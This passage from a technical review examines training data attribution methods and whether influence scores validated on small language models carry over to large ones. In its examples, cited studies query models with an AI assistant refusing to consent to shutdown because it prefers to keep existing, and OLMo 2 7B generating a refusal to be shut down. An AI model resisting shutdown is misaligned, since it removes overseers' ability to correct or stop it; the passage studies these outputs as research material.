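The evidence that generalization becomes more abstract with model size comes mainly from Grosse and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find influential training passages for the same queries in models of 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to consent to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

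For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 highest-scoring passages all share short strings of words with this exchange but are at best vaguely related to it in meaning. One describes Anglican churches in the American colonies that had grown used to "existing" under their own authority. Another argues that an Israeli government without a majority has no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage comes from a science fiction story in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, asks why its human companions have to leave. Another describes a man close to dying of thirst in the desert. These passages share few words with the exchange, but they are also about wanting to survive or not to be left alone.

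Other queries show the same change:

| Query | Passage for the 810M model | Influence | Passage for the 52B model | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | a comment on parody that contains "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | an article on designing safe goals for AI agents | 0.126 |
| A joke about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada | a post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | 2.570 | a satire on Brexit | 0.096 |
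| A word problem about selling clips | a legal text about clips in an elevator accident | 0.411 | a worked calculation about numbers of friends | 0.081 |
| A superintelligent agent's plan for making paperclips | the word "paper", repeated hundreds of times | 0.910 | an essay on the dangers of self-aware machines | 0.075 |
| How economists measure inflation | an economics text that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.122 | an economics text that names the Consumer Price Index | 0.055 |

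An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole reply by about 1. Another copy of the comment on parody would therefore almost double the probability of the first reply in the small model, while another copy of the article on AI agents would raise it by about 13% in the large one. The large model's scores are lower in every row, though the exact ratios mean little because some of its passages are not the top-ranked ones. Grosse and colleagues also conclude that the outputs they studied came from the combined contributions of many passages, so retraining a large model without a few top passages might change little even if their scores were correct.

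Some outputs have similar sources regardless of model size. At every size, the top passages for simple facts, such as the one about inflation, often contained the answer, and the top 100 passages for famous quotations all contained nearly identical text. Tests on small models are more relevant to these outputs than to role-play or reasoning.

Grosse and colleagues also tested whether influence crosses languages. They took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a query about water, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and computed the same passages' influence on the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and increased with model size. The test does not require anyone to judge what a passage is about. But each model was tested with its own top ten passages, and the smallest model's passages matched the shutdown query mainly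 through English words, which translation removes. So the result may partly repeat the finding about shared words.

### How the search shaped the examples

Computing a gradient for every passage in the pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore searched only a sample of at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, and used each gradient for many queries at once. They also tried searching only the 10,000 passages whose words best matched each query, but this would miss passages related only by theme. They estimated from the distribution of scores that, for most queries, about 5 million unfiltered passages would include ten as influential as the top ten from the word search. More influential passages probably remained in the rest of the corpus.

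Grosse and colleagues also skipped passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They measured concentration by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared token influences by the sum of their absolute values, and rejected passages that scored above 2/3. A passage whose influence is split equally between two tokens scores 0.71 and is rejected, while one split equally among three scores 0.58 and is kept. They do not know whether the rejected passages are errors or real influences. The rule removes some of the matches that depend most on specific words, so a model's sources look more thematic than they do in the raw ranking. It cannot easily explain the difference between model sizes, since the small model's remaining passages still matched mainly on words.

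How abstract the results look also depends on which layers the calculation includes. When Grosse and colleagues restricted it to the middle third of the 52-billion-parameter model's layers, the top passages were mostly thematic. When they used only the upper or lower third, the top passages shared phrases with the query, such as "survive and thrive", so word-level influence is still present in the large model.

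The queries may exaggerate the trend. A fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models wrote many of the replies, including the refusal to be shut down. The smallest model might almost never produce such a reply, so its top-ranked passages may reflect how it processes unfamiliar text more than where its own behaviour comes from. Grosse and colleagues are unsure how far their conclusions apply to the full-sized assistant.

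The evidence that larger models generalize more abstractly comes from reading passages and comparing scores, not from retraining models. The numerical check of EK-FAC covered only models with up to 810 million parameters.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models of 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They concluded in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that reasoning draws on text about how to do something. For factual questions, documents supporting the fact were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. The models may have learned the other facts from less direct evidence, or the scores may have missed the supporting documents. Like Grosse and colleagues, they searched only a sample of the training data, so some supporting documents may not have been among the candidates.

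### Small models trained with and without the evidence

Sindlinger and colleagues knew which sentences contained the evidence because they chose a grammatical property and trained their much smaller GPT-2 models with and without sentences that had it. The training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences that differ only in that property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and counted the model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

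To find the sources of a correct choice, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on the ungrammatical sentence from its influence on the grammatical one. This cancels influence on whatever the two sentences share. They then measured precision, the share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences that had the property. For this they used pairs that only the model trained on all the data got right. The table gives precision, in percent, for the largest training set.

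| Property | Example | K-FAC | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | 86 | 78 | 77 |
| Words that need a negation or similar context | I'm not playing anymore | 51 | 45 | 35 |
| "Which" followed by its noun | Which girls ran? | 50 | 15 | 37 |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | 30 | 20 | 12 |

Precision was lower for facts than for most of these properties. The researchers counted a sentence as a hit if it mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Paris and France. The best method reached 35% precision on openly licensed text and 26% on Wikipedia.

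Precision for reflexives was much higher in models trained on less text. The last column below is calculated from the number of retrieved sentences containing a reflexive, assuming ten retrievals for each of the 1,000 pairs. It covers all pairs, so its last value is higher than the 30% above.

| Training tokens | Parameters | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy without reflexives | Top-ten sentences with a reflexive |
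|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 million | 125 million | 58.1% | 61.7% | 73% |
| 130 million | 125 million | 59.6% | 56.9% | 74% |
| 1.3 billion | 125 million | 74.7% | 30.5% | 50% |
| 5.6 billion | 356 million | 75.0% | 49.9% | 44% |

Most of the decline happened between 130 million and 1.3 billion tokens, with model size unchanged. More training text can therefore make the retrieved evidence less direct even if the model doesn't get larger, although the pool of candidate sentences also grew. For the other three properties, the same calculation gives an increase of 8 to 11 percentage points from the smallest to the largest training set.

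The comparison with accuracy is more troubling for small-scale validation. With 68 million tokens, the model had barely learned reflexives. It scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and removing every sentence with a reflexive from the training data did not lower its accuracy. Yet nearly three quarters of the retrieved sentences contained a reflexive. With 1.3 billion tokens, the same removal lowered accuracy by 44 points, but only half of the retrieved sentences contained one. Precision was highest where removing the sentences counted as correct affected accuracy least. These are single training runs, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

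Many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues say this shift towards related structures is consistent with larger models being more abstract.

Facts also depended on less direct evidence, even in these small models. The model trained on openly licensed text had learned 113 of the facts its corpus supported. The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a learned fact. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity appeared in at least 30,000 sentences. The retrained model still got 61 of the 113 facts right. In the same test, the model trained on Wikipedia still got 398 of 659 right. Some of these may be lucky guesses of common answers, and the remaining sentences about very common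 entities may have helped with others. Still, small models don't appear to learn facts only from sentences that state them.

### Retraining without indirect evidence

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested whether influence functions can find such indirect evidence. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, differing only in their initial parameters, and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they:

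1. used EK-FAC to rank all training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for grammatical sentences in one set of pairs;
2. filtered out direct evidence, meaning sentences that contain the phenomenon itself;
3. removed the 60,000 highest-ranked remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained from the same initial parameters;
4. measured accuracy on other pairs that they had not used for the ranking.

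For comparison, the researchers removed either 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the pairs according to BM25. Where a phenomenon had enough direct evidence, they also removed 60,000 random sentences that contained it. In total, they retrained 270 models.

Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random sentences for every phenomenon and every initialization. The average extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for the five phenomena with enough direct evidence for all the comparisons.

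| Phenomenon | All data | Without random sentences | Without BM25 matches | Without direct evidence | Without indirect evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agrees with a nearby subject | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 92.3 | 89.9 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | 73.6 | 76.5 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 64.2 |
| Passive | 86.9 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 84.0 | 80.8 |
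| Quantifiers such as "more than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 71.3 | 40.1 |

Shared structure explains the effect better than shared vocabulary does. Removing the BM25 matches made little difference in these five cases, and for the 11 phenomena where a comparison was possible, the indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" was influential for sentences such as "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves". In both, a phrase separates the subject from the verb and the reflexive agrees with the subject, but only the second has a relative clause. The effect was also specific, since removing the indirect evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on any other by a median of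 0.3.

The comparison with direct evidence is less informative than it looks, because Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences by influence and the direct ones at random. Some of the indirect evidence is also nearly direct. For example, the phrase "those products" shows that a plural noun follows "those", but it passed the filter for that rule because "products" was not on a word list.

The largest losses need caution for a different reason. Accuracy on one reflexive construction fell from 55% to 6%, but a model that had merely lost its knowledge would guess and score about 50%. This model must have acquired a strong preference for the wrong sentences. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that, for poorly learned phenomena, removal may only shift preferences tied to the templates of the test sentences.

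Despite these problems, this experiment tests indirect influence by retraining, which neither large-model study does in the evidence described here. But it validates a group of 60,000 sentences, not the score of any individual sentence.

### Could a small-scale test validate the wrong thing?

A test on a small model could mislead if a large model draws on a different kind of evidence. Suppose a document's true effect on a query has two unrelated parts, one from shared wording and one from shared themes, and a method captures the first perfectly but misses the second. If wording accounts for 90% of the variance in effects on a small model, the method's scores correlate with the true effects at √0.9, or about 0.95. If wording accounts for only 30% in a large model, the correlation falls to √0.3, or about 0.55, even though the method still captures the wording part perfectly.

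The results for reflexives make this a realistic concern. BM25 had perfect precision there, so anyone judging by precision alone would choose a method that only matches words. Such tests also favour direct evidence by design. Sindlinger and colleagues needed properties that they could filter out and that plausibly depended on particular sentences, and they measured precision only on pairs where filtering had changed the answer. Behaviour with many scattered sources is difficult to test this way.

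Retraining tests are less vulnerable because they measure a document's effect regardless of how closely it resembles the query. But a method's low LDS can still come largely from word-level effects, as TF-IDF's results in pretraining suggest. In that case, the score doesn't show how well the method would detect thematic influence in a model that relied more heavily on such influence.

The concern does not apply to all small-scale validation, because small models also learn from indirect evidence. Dai and colleagues showed that EK-FAC can find some of this evidence in a model about 800 times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter one. Testers can therefore include indirect evidence in their experiments as well as word-level cases, but they cannot assume that success with grammatical structure carries over to satire, role-play or mathematical reasoning. Dai and colleagues cite Khaddaj and colleagues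 as a reason to think their own method may remain valid on larger models, but they cite Grosse and colleagues as a reason to expect different kinds of influential sentences there.

### Why plausible matches cannot settle the question

More optimistically, the thematic matches could be evidence that attribution scores are better on large models. On this reading, a story about a computer that does not want to be left alone is a sensible source for a refusal to be shut down, while a passage about Anglican bishops looks like a mistake.

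The small model's odd matches may still be correct. If the model responds mainly to words, a passage containing "continue existing" could raise the probability of that phrase. The numerical check at 810 million parameters included the shutdown and paperclip queries, and EK-FAC's scores correlated with the results of a local change to the model. Each correlation covered only 500 training passages, so the check provides little evidence about the very top of the ranking, but it gives no reason to dismiss those matches for looking silly.

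A sensible theme also doesn't show that a passage had an effect. Two texts on the same subject can produce similar gradients even if removing one would hardly change the model's output on the other. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a passage that did have an effect. Chang and colleagues found that the passages TrackStar chose raised the model's probability of a fact more than sentences known to state it did.

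Influence scores can also contradict a reader's sense of relevance for reasons that are hard to determine. Grosse and colleagues tested the invented statement that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Training sentences that gave the office before the name had a high influence on that statement. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the office altogether left it unchanged. Both orders state the same fact to a reader, but the models may have failed to connect them, or the influence function may have missed a connection that forms only over a full training run.

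Sometimes the scoring formula produces matches that look like diffuse evidence. On Wikipedia, 22% of the sentences that K-FAC retrieved for facts had no finite verb (for example, "Buenos Aires, October 23."). Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

Dai and colleagues suggest a more disciplined way to use plausibility, which is to let an established theory predict what should matter. They grouped the 15 phenomena by how much indirect evidence the phenomena shared, and the grouping recovered three of the five grammatical categories that contain more than one phenomenon. This is better than judging passages one at a time, because linguists defined the categories independently of the scores. But it doesn't replace retraining, and no comparable theory predicts which texts should teach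 a model to write satire or resist being shut down.

A more direct test would be to remove the small model's top passages from both models' training sets, then do the same with the large model's top passages, and compare the effect of each removal with that of removing matched random text. If thematic passages matter mainly to large models, removing them should change the large model much more than the small one. Training an 810-million-parameter model on the data Dai and colleagues used would take roughly 12 times as much compute as one of their runs, or about 11 days on one H100. A few dozen runs are feasible, but a model of that size trained on so little text might not generalize in the way that Grosse and colleagues observed.

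## How far can small-scale validation be extrapolated?

The LDS comparison across model sizes ends at 1.38 billion parameters, and a frontier model with a trillion parameters or more would be about a thousand times larger. The simplest way to extrapolate that far is to fit a trend to the small models' LDS scores and extend it.

### A trend line from four scores

LoGra suits this exercise because it uses gradients and its scores look steady. Dagli and colleagues report an LDS of 0.1126 at 286 million parameters, 0.1272 at 537 million, 0.1138 at 897 million and 0.1139 at 1.38 billion. A least-squares line fitted to these scores against the base-10 logarithm of model size has a slope of −0.003 per tenfold increase in size. The 95% interval for the slope is ±0.07, so the score could plausibly fall or rise by more than half in a model ten times larger.

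The uncertainty of the line grows with distance from the measured sizes. At a log-size x, the half-width of the 95% interval is

t · s · √(1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of models, x̄ is their average log-size, s is the typical scatter of the scores around the line, and t is a multiplier that is large when there are few points. Here n is 4, s is 0.0084, t is 4.30 and the sum of squares is 0.260. A model with 1.38 trillion parameters lies 3.32 units above the average, so the half-width is 4.30 × 0.0084 × √(0.25 + 11.02/0.260), or about 0.24.

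| Parameters | LDS on the line | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 billion | 0.113 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| 138 billion | 0.110 | −0.06 to 0.28 |
| 1.38 trillion | 0.107 | −0.13 to 0.34 |

At the largest size, the interval is wide enough that LoGra could be useless or three times as accurate as it is now. Even this interval may be too narrow, because LoGra could not run to completion at 1.38 billion parameters and its value there may be unreliable. Without that value, the interval's half-width is 1.4, so it covers every value a correlation can take.

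The conclusion also depends on which measure the line is fitted to. The ratio of LoGra's LDS to that of TF-IDF, which only matches words, falls slightly as models get larger. A line fitted to this ratio reaches 1.03 at 1.38 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.54 to 1.52. Results from the same four models therefore suggest that LoGra stays as accurate as it is if the line is fitted to its LDS, but that it ends up no better than word matching if the line is fitted to the ratio.

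The extrapolation is also uncertain because training data grew along with model size, from 2.7 billion to 18.2 billion tokens, so the line combines the effects of both. Suppose that each tenfold increase in parameters raises the LDS by 0.06 and each tenfold increase in tokens lowers it by 0.05. The two effects would almost cancel, and the line would look flat. If tokens kept growing at the same rate, the 1.38-trillion-parameter model would be trained on about 79 trillion tokens. If it were trained on 8 trillion instead, its LDS would be 0.05 higher than the line predicts.

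There is also no good reason to expect a straight line. Suppose some error lowers the LDS in proportion to the square root of model size, and lowers it by 0.002 at 1.38 billion parameters. This reduction would grow by only 0.001 between the smallest and largest measured models, far less than the scatter, but it would reach 0.063 at 1.38 trillion parameters, more than half of LoGra's score.

If Dagli and colleagues' test were repeated at 13.8 billion parameters and the new score fell about as close to the line as the others, the half-width at 1.38 trillion would shrink from 0.24 to about 0.065. With 256 subsets of 30% and tokens growing as before, the test would take about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 0.4% of the compute of Grok 4's training run. That is too much compute for most universities but not for a frontier developer. The result would still not show whether the trend stays straight beyond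 13.8 billion parameters.

### Proxies, tested ranges and decisions

Researchers disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some argue for relying on small models because developers must choose training data anyway, and small experiments are better than none. Large and small models share an architecture, an objective and much of their training text. Khaddaj and colleagues found that their losses were closely correlated, and tokens that Coalson and colleagues selected with a small model also made larger models less toxic. The known reversals mostly involve heavy repetition, low-quality text or close alternatives, so developers can watch for them.

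Others limit their conclusions to the sizes they tested. Sindlinger and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the patterns they found hold at larger scale. The best argument for this caution is that several sources of error start small and grow, as in the square-root example, so steady results in small models are weak evidence of steady results in larger ones. But the same caution, applied strictly, would also rule out conclusions about a model with a new learning rate or corpus. The strongest reasons for treating size differently are measured effects, such as gradient compression that loses more accuracy in larger models and documents that change from harmful to helpful as models grow.

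These views conflict less when the claim is specific. The evidence for relying on proxies is fairly good for broad kinds of text. But nobody has shown that a small model's scores for individual documents carry over to larger models, so the cautious view is better supported there.

Matlin and colleagues propose instead judging attribution by the pretraining decisions it improves. A developer would use attribution to find a property that useful documents share, turn the property into a rule for selecting data, and test the rule on a new corpus. The comparison must include the compute used to discover the rule. If attribution takes 2 × 10²⁰ operations and training takes 10²¹, a selection method that needs less compute gets the same total of 1.2 × 10²¹ operations and can use the remainder for extra training or for trying other mixtures. They write that their position fails if rules derived from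 attribution do not beat selection by perplexity or by a classifier when total compute is equal.

They also separate questions that attribution papers often run together:

| Question | Evidence it requires | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | attribution scores for a stated counterfactual | that the same data will help in future training |
| What explains the contribution? | inspection of the documents and of rival explanations | that the model depends on the property a reader sees |
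| Does the pattern predict new cases? | predictions on data not used to find the pattern | that changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does changing the data help? | a comparison that isolates the change | that the explanation was right, or that the rule transfers |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | a separately tested account of the mechanism | that the account identifies the best data to use next |

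Coalson and colleagues' token selections transferred between model sizes, but Matlin and colleagues point out that the transfer test reused the same token positions in the same text. The test therefore doesn't show whether the property underlying the selections would identify toxic text in another corpus, or do so better than a classifier that needs little compute.

This standard has an advantage for large models because a rule such as "keep pages with worked solutions" is easier to test on them than millions of separate scores. But it still requires extrapolation, since the example protocol from Matlin and colleagues uses models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and they report no experiments of their own. A rule could also fail because the idea about the data was wrong or because the scores were inaccurate, so they recommend retraining small models to tell the two apart. Even a useful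 rule would not be enough for a rights holder to learn how much one book contributed, or for an investigator to learn why a deployed model gave a particular answer.

### What small-to-large citations cover

Researchers who validate a method on small models often need a reason to think it works on larger ones. Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments on 67-million-parameter models took about 5,700 GPU-hours. They did not have enough compute to run the same test at a larger scale, so they infer from Khaddaj and colleagues' results that their method may remain valid there.

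That inference has two parts. The first is that sentences which matter to a small model also matter to a large one. The cited result supports this indirectly, since it comes from comparing ten whole datasets, whereas Dai and colleagues removed 2.5% of one corpus. The second is that EK-FAC, run on a large model, would still find the sentences that matter to that model. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test this in their language-model experiments. Dai and colleagues word the inference cautiously and add that even their own retraining does not show that the scores predict how large an effect will be.

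Other researchers support larger sizes with a lighter check of their own. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, start from the observation that some layers' gradients are more informative than others. They learn a weight for each group of parameters and use it to rescale that group's contribution to the score. They computed the LDS on GPT-2 small and then applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model without retraining it. The same gap between the model used for validation and the model of interest appears elsewhere:

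| Work | Largest model with a numerical ground truth | Largest model used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | 810 million (local change to the model, no retraining) | 52 billion | 64 |
| Dagli and colleagues | 1.38 billion (LDS) | 32 billion | 23 |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 124 million (LDS) | 8 billion | 65 |

At the larger sizes, Dagli and colleagues give qualitative examples. In one, OLMo 2 7B was given a sentence about humans trying to shut it down and generated a refusal to be shut down or silenced. STRIDE ranked advice to federal contractors about a US government shutdown as the most influential text. Grosse and colleagues, by contrast, found passages about survival for a similar query on their 52-billion-parameter model. The difference could come from the model, the method or the corpus, and only a causal test could show which.

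### Tail-patch tests and the Llama 3 check

A tail-patch test is the most common substitute for retraining a large model, although it misses what the model learned from a document earlier in training. Results from Li, Le and colleagues are useful for checking this substitute, because they computed both tail-patch scores and the retraining-based LDS for the same methods on the same GPT-2 model. They trained the model from scratch on 232,585 Wikipedia passages, retrained it on 100 random halves of the data for the LDS, and used the 128 highest-scoring passages for each tail-patch step. The table gives the results without their learned weights.

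| Method | LDS | Rank | Tail-patch score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC on compressed gradients | 0.151 | 1 | 5.54% | 3 |
| TRAK | 0.127 | 2 | 7.77% | 1 |
| LoGra | 0.114 | 3 | 6.34% | 2 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.063 | 4 | 4.66% | 4 |

The plain product ranks last on both tests, but the method that ranks first on the retraining test (LDS) ranks only third on the tail-patch test. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.4. Each ranking may be valid for what its test measures, since the LDS depends on scores across the whole corpus and the tail-patch test only on the top of the ranking. Still, a developer who chose a method by tail-patch score would have picked the wrong one for predicting the effect of removing data.

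Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) report better agreement in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains the model towards and away from a generated text, then ranks training passages by how much their loss differs between the two versions. They trained a GPT-2-style model on 2 million tokens of books, removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages for each of four generated texts, and retrained. Removing the passages DABGO ranked highest raised the loss most, and DABGO also had the highest tail-patch scores when the step used ten or more passages. This is weak evidence, because it comes from four queries on one very small model. Their version of the tail-patch test also ignores the direction of the change, so a passage that makes the text less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. A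 step on ten random passages changed the text's probability by 50% on average.

Li, Le and colleagues' check on Llama 3 8B Instruct shows a more basic limit. They assumed that Meta had trained the model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and took 99,642 passages from it as candidates. They prompted the model with 500 snippets from these passages and used its continuations as queries. For each query, they took one training step on the top-ranked passage and measured the change in the query's log-likelihood. Random passages scored −0.07. The learned weights raised the score from 0.04 to 0.65 for the plain gradient product and from 1.78 to 1.92 for LoGra.

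The scores could look much the same even if Meta had not used OpenWebText, because a training step on a similar passage usually makes a text more likely, even if the model has never seen that passage before. The check shows that the weights help find text from which the finished model would learn something relevant to the query, but it gives no evidence about where the model's output came from.

### Changing the data late in training

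An ablation near the end of training comes closer to the original question. The developer takes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from shortly before the end of training, then finishes training with and without the chosen documents. Matlin and colleagues recommend such trials before larger runs. Twenty branches that each repeat the last 5% of training take as much compute as one full run, whereas the LDS with 256 subsets, each containing 30% of the training data, takes as much as 77 full runs.

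The counterfactual is a model that trained on the documents early but not late. If the model had already learned a fact, removing the fact's source from the last phase changes little, however important that source was at first. Conversely, a document may help late in training only because the model has by then learned enough to use it. Testing only the last phase probably also overstates the accuracy of attribution methods, since Deng and colleagues found that predictions were more accurate for examples near the end of a run.

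Unlearning takes even less compute. Researchers train the finished model to perform worse on selected text, then check whether a behaviour weakens. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used attribution to map which parts of the pretraining corpus support social and scientific reasoning in OLMo 3 7B, then applied targeted unlearning. In a later paper, they call unlearning an imperfect proxy for retraining. It can suppress a skill without removing it, so the behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts. It can also damage related knowledge.

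### Planted facts and filtered fine-tuning

Planting invented facts, as Yu and colleagues do, gives researchers a known answer at any model size. *DataDignity* (2026) describes a similar design, in which public chat models continue pretraining on invented encyclopedia articles and then answer questions about them. Comparing each model with its earlier version, which saw none of the articles, shows the articles' combined effect without retraining from scratch.

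Testing on planted facts does not measure the effect of each document. *DataDignity* counts an answer as correctly traced if any valid version of the source article appears among the top results, regardless of which version influenced the model most. The benchmark also includes misleading "anti-documents" that never count as correct. If a model trained on one that affected its response, an accurate method would score lower for finding it. A planted fact is also new, recently learned and isolated, whereas a model may have learned an ordinary fact from thousands of documents over months of training. These conditions make the sources of planted facts easier to find, so a method's failure on them is more informative than its success.

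Filtered fine-tuning tests behaviour instead of facts. *Concept Influence*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes retraining models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest influence. It measures influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents a behaviour, rather than on the exact wording of one output.

Fine-tuning on only the top-ranked examples tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, while fine-tuning without them tests whether they are necessary. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 examples each teach flattery equally well. Fine-tuning on any 1,000 of those 3,000 produces a flattering model, but removing the same 1,000 changes little because the other 2,000 remain. Researchers therefore need both tests to learn whether a behaviour has a few sources or many. Neither test measures how much pretraining contributed.

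### Access to corpora and checkpoints

Outside researchers can run only the checks for which developers have released the necessary material:

| Check | Training corpus | Earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tail-patch test | needed to find actual sources | not needed |
| Late ablation | needed for the final phase | needed |
| Unlearning | needed to choose actual training text | not needed |
| Planted facts | only the planted documents | not needed |
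| Filtered fine-tuning | only the fine-tuning data | the model before fine-tuning |
| Full retraining | needed in full | not needed |

To repeat the end of a run faithfully, researchers also need the data order and the optimizer state. Trajectory-based attribution requires many checkpoints as well as the corpus.

The Pythia models (up to 12 billion parameters) and the OLMo models (up to 32 billion) come with their training data and intermediate checkpoints. Nvidia has released training data for Nemotron 3. The developers of Llama, DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax publish weights but not the pretraining corpus, so outsiders can plant facts in these models or fine-tune them but cannot trace an answer to the pretraining text it came from. Open corpora contain wrong labels and formatting errors, which can distort the results of studies that group documents by source or topic.

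### How frontier developers have validated attribution

Frontier developers have the corpora and checkpoints that outsiders lack, but their published validation is also indirect. Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic ran their numerical check only on models of up to 810 million parameters. Chang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used tail-patch and retrieval tests instead of retraining.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the cause was a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigation did not trace the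 behaviour to individual documents.

This is strong evidence about where the habit was concentrated, and it comes from the deployed product rather than a small proxy. It does not by itself show how the habit spread to other personalities. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature-related words from the training data, so if the habit then faded, we could not tell from that how much each step contributed. The case also shows that a reward, rather than a document, can cause a behaviour, and attribution to pretraining text would miss such a cause.

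None of these publications compares attribution scores with retrained versions of a frontier model. The compute required explains this for pretraining but not for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model once on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. Computing an LDS by fine-tuning it on 100 random halves of those examples would take 1.5 × 10²¹, which is about four times the compute of the same kind of test on pretraining a 286-million-parameter model and about 0.0003% of the compute of Grok 4's training run. A frontier developer could therefore measure attribution accuracy for fine-tuning on its largest model, without extrapolating from smaller ones.
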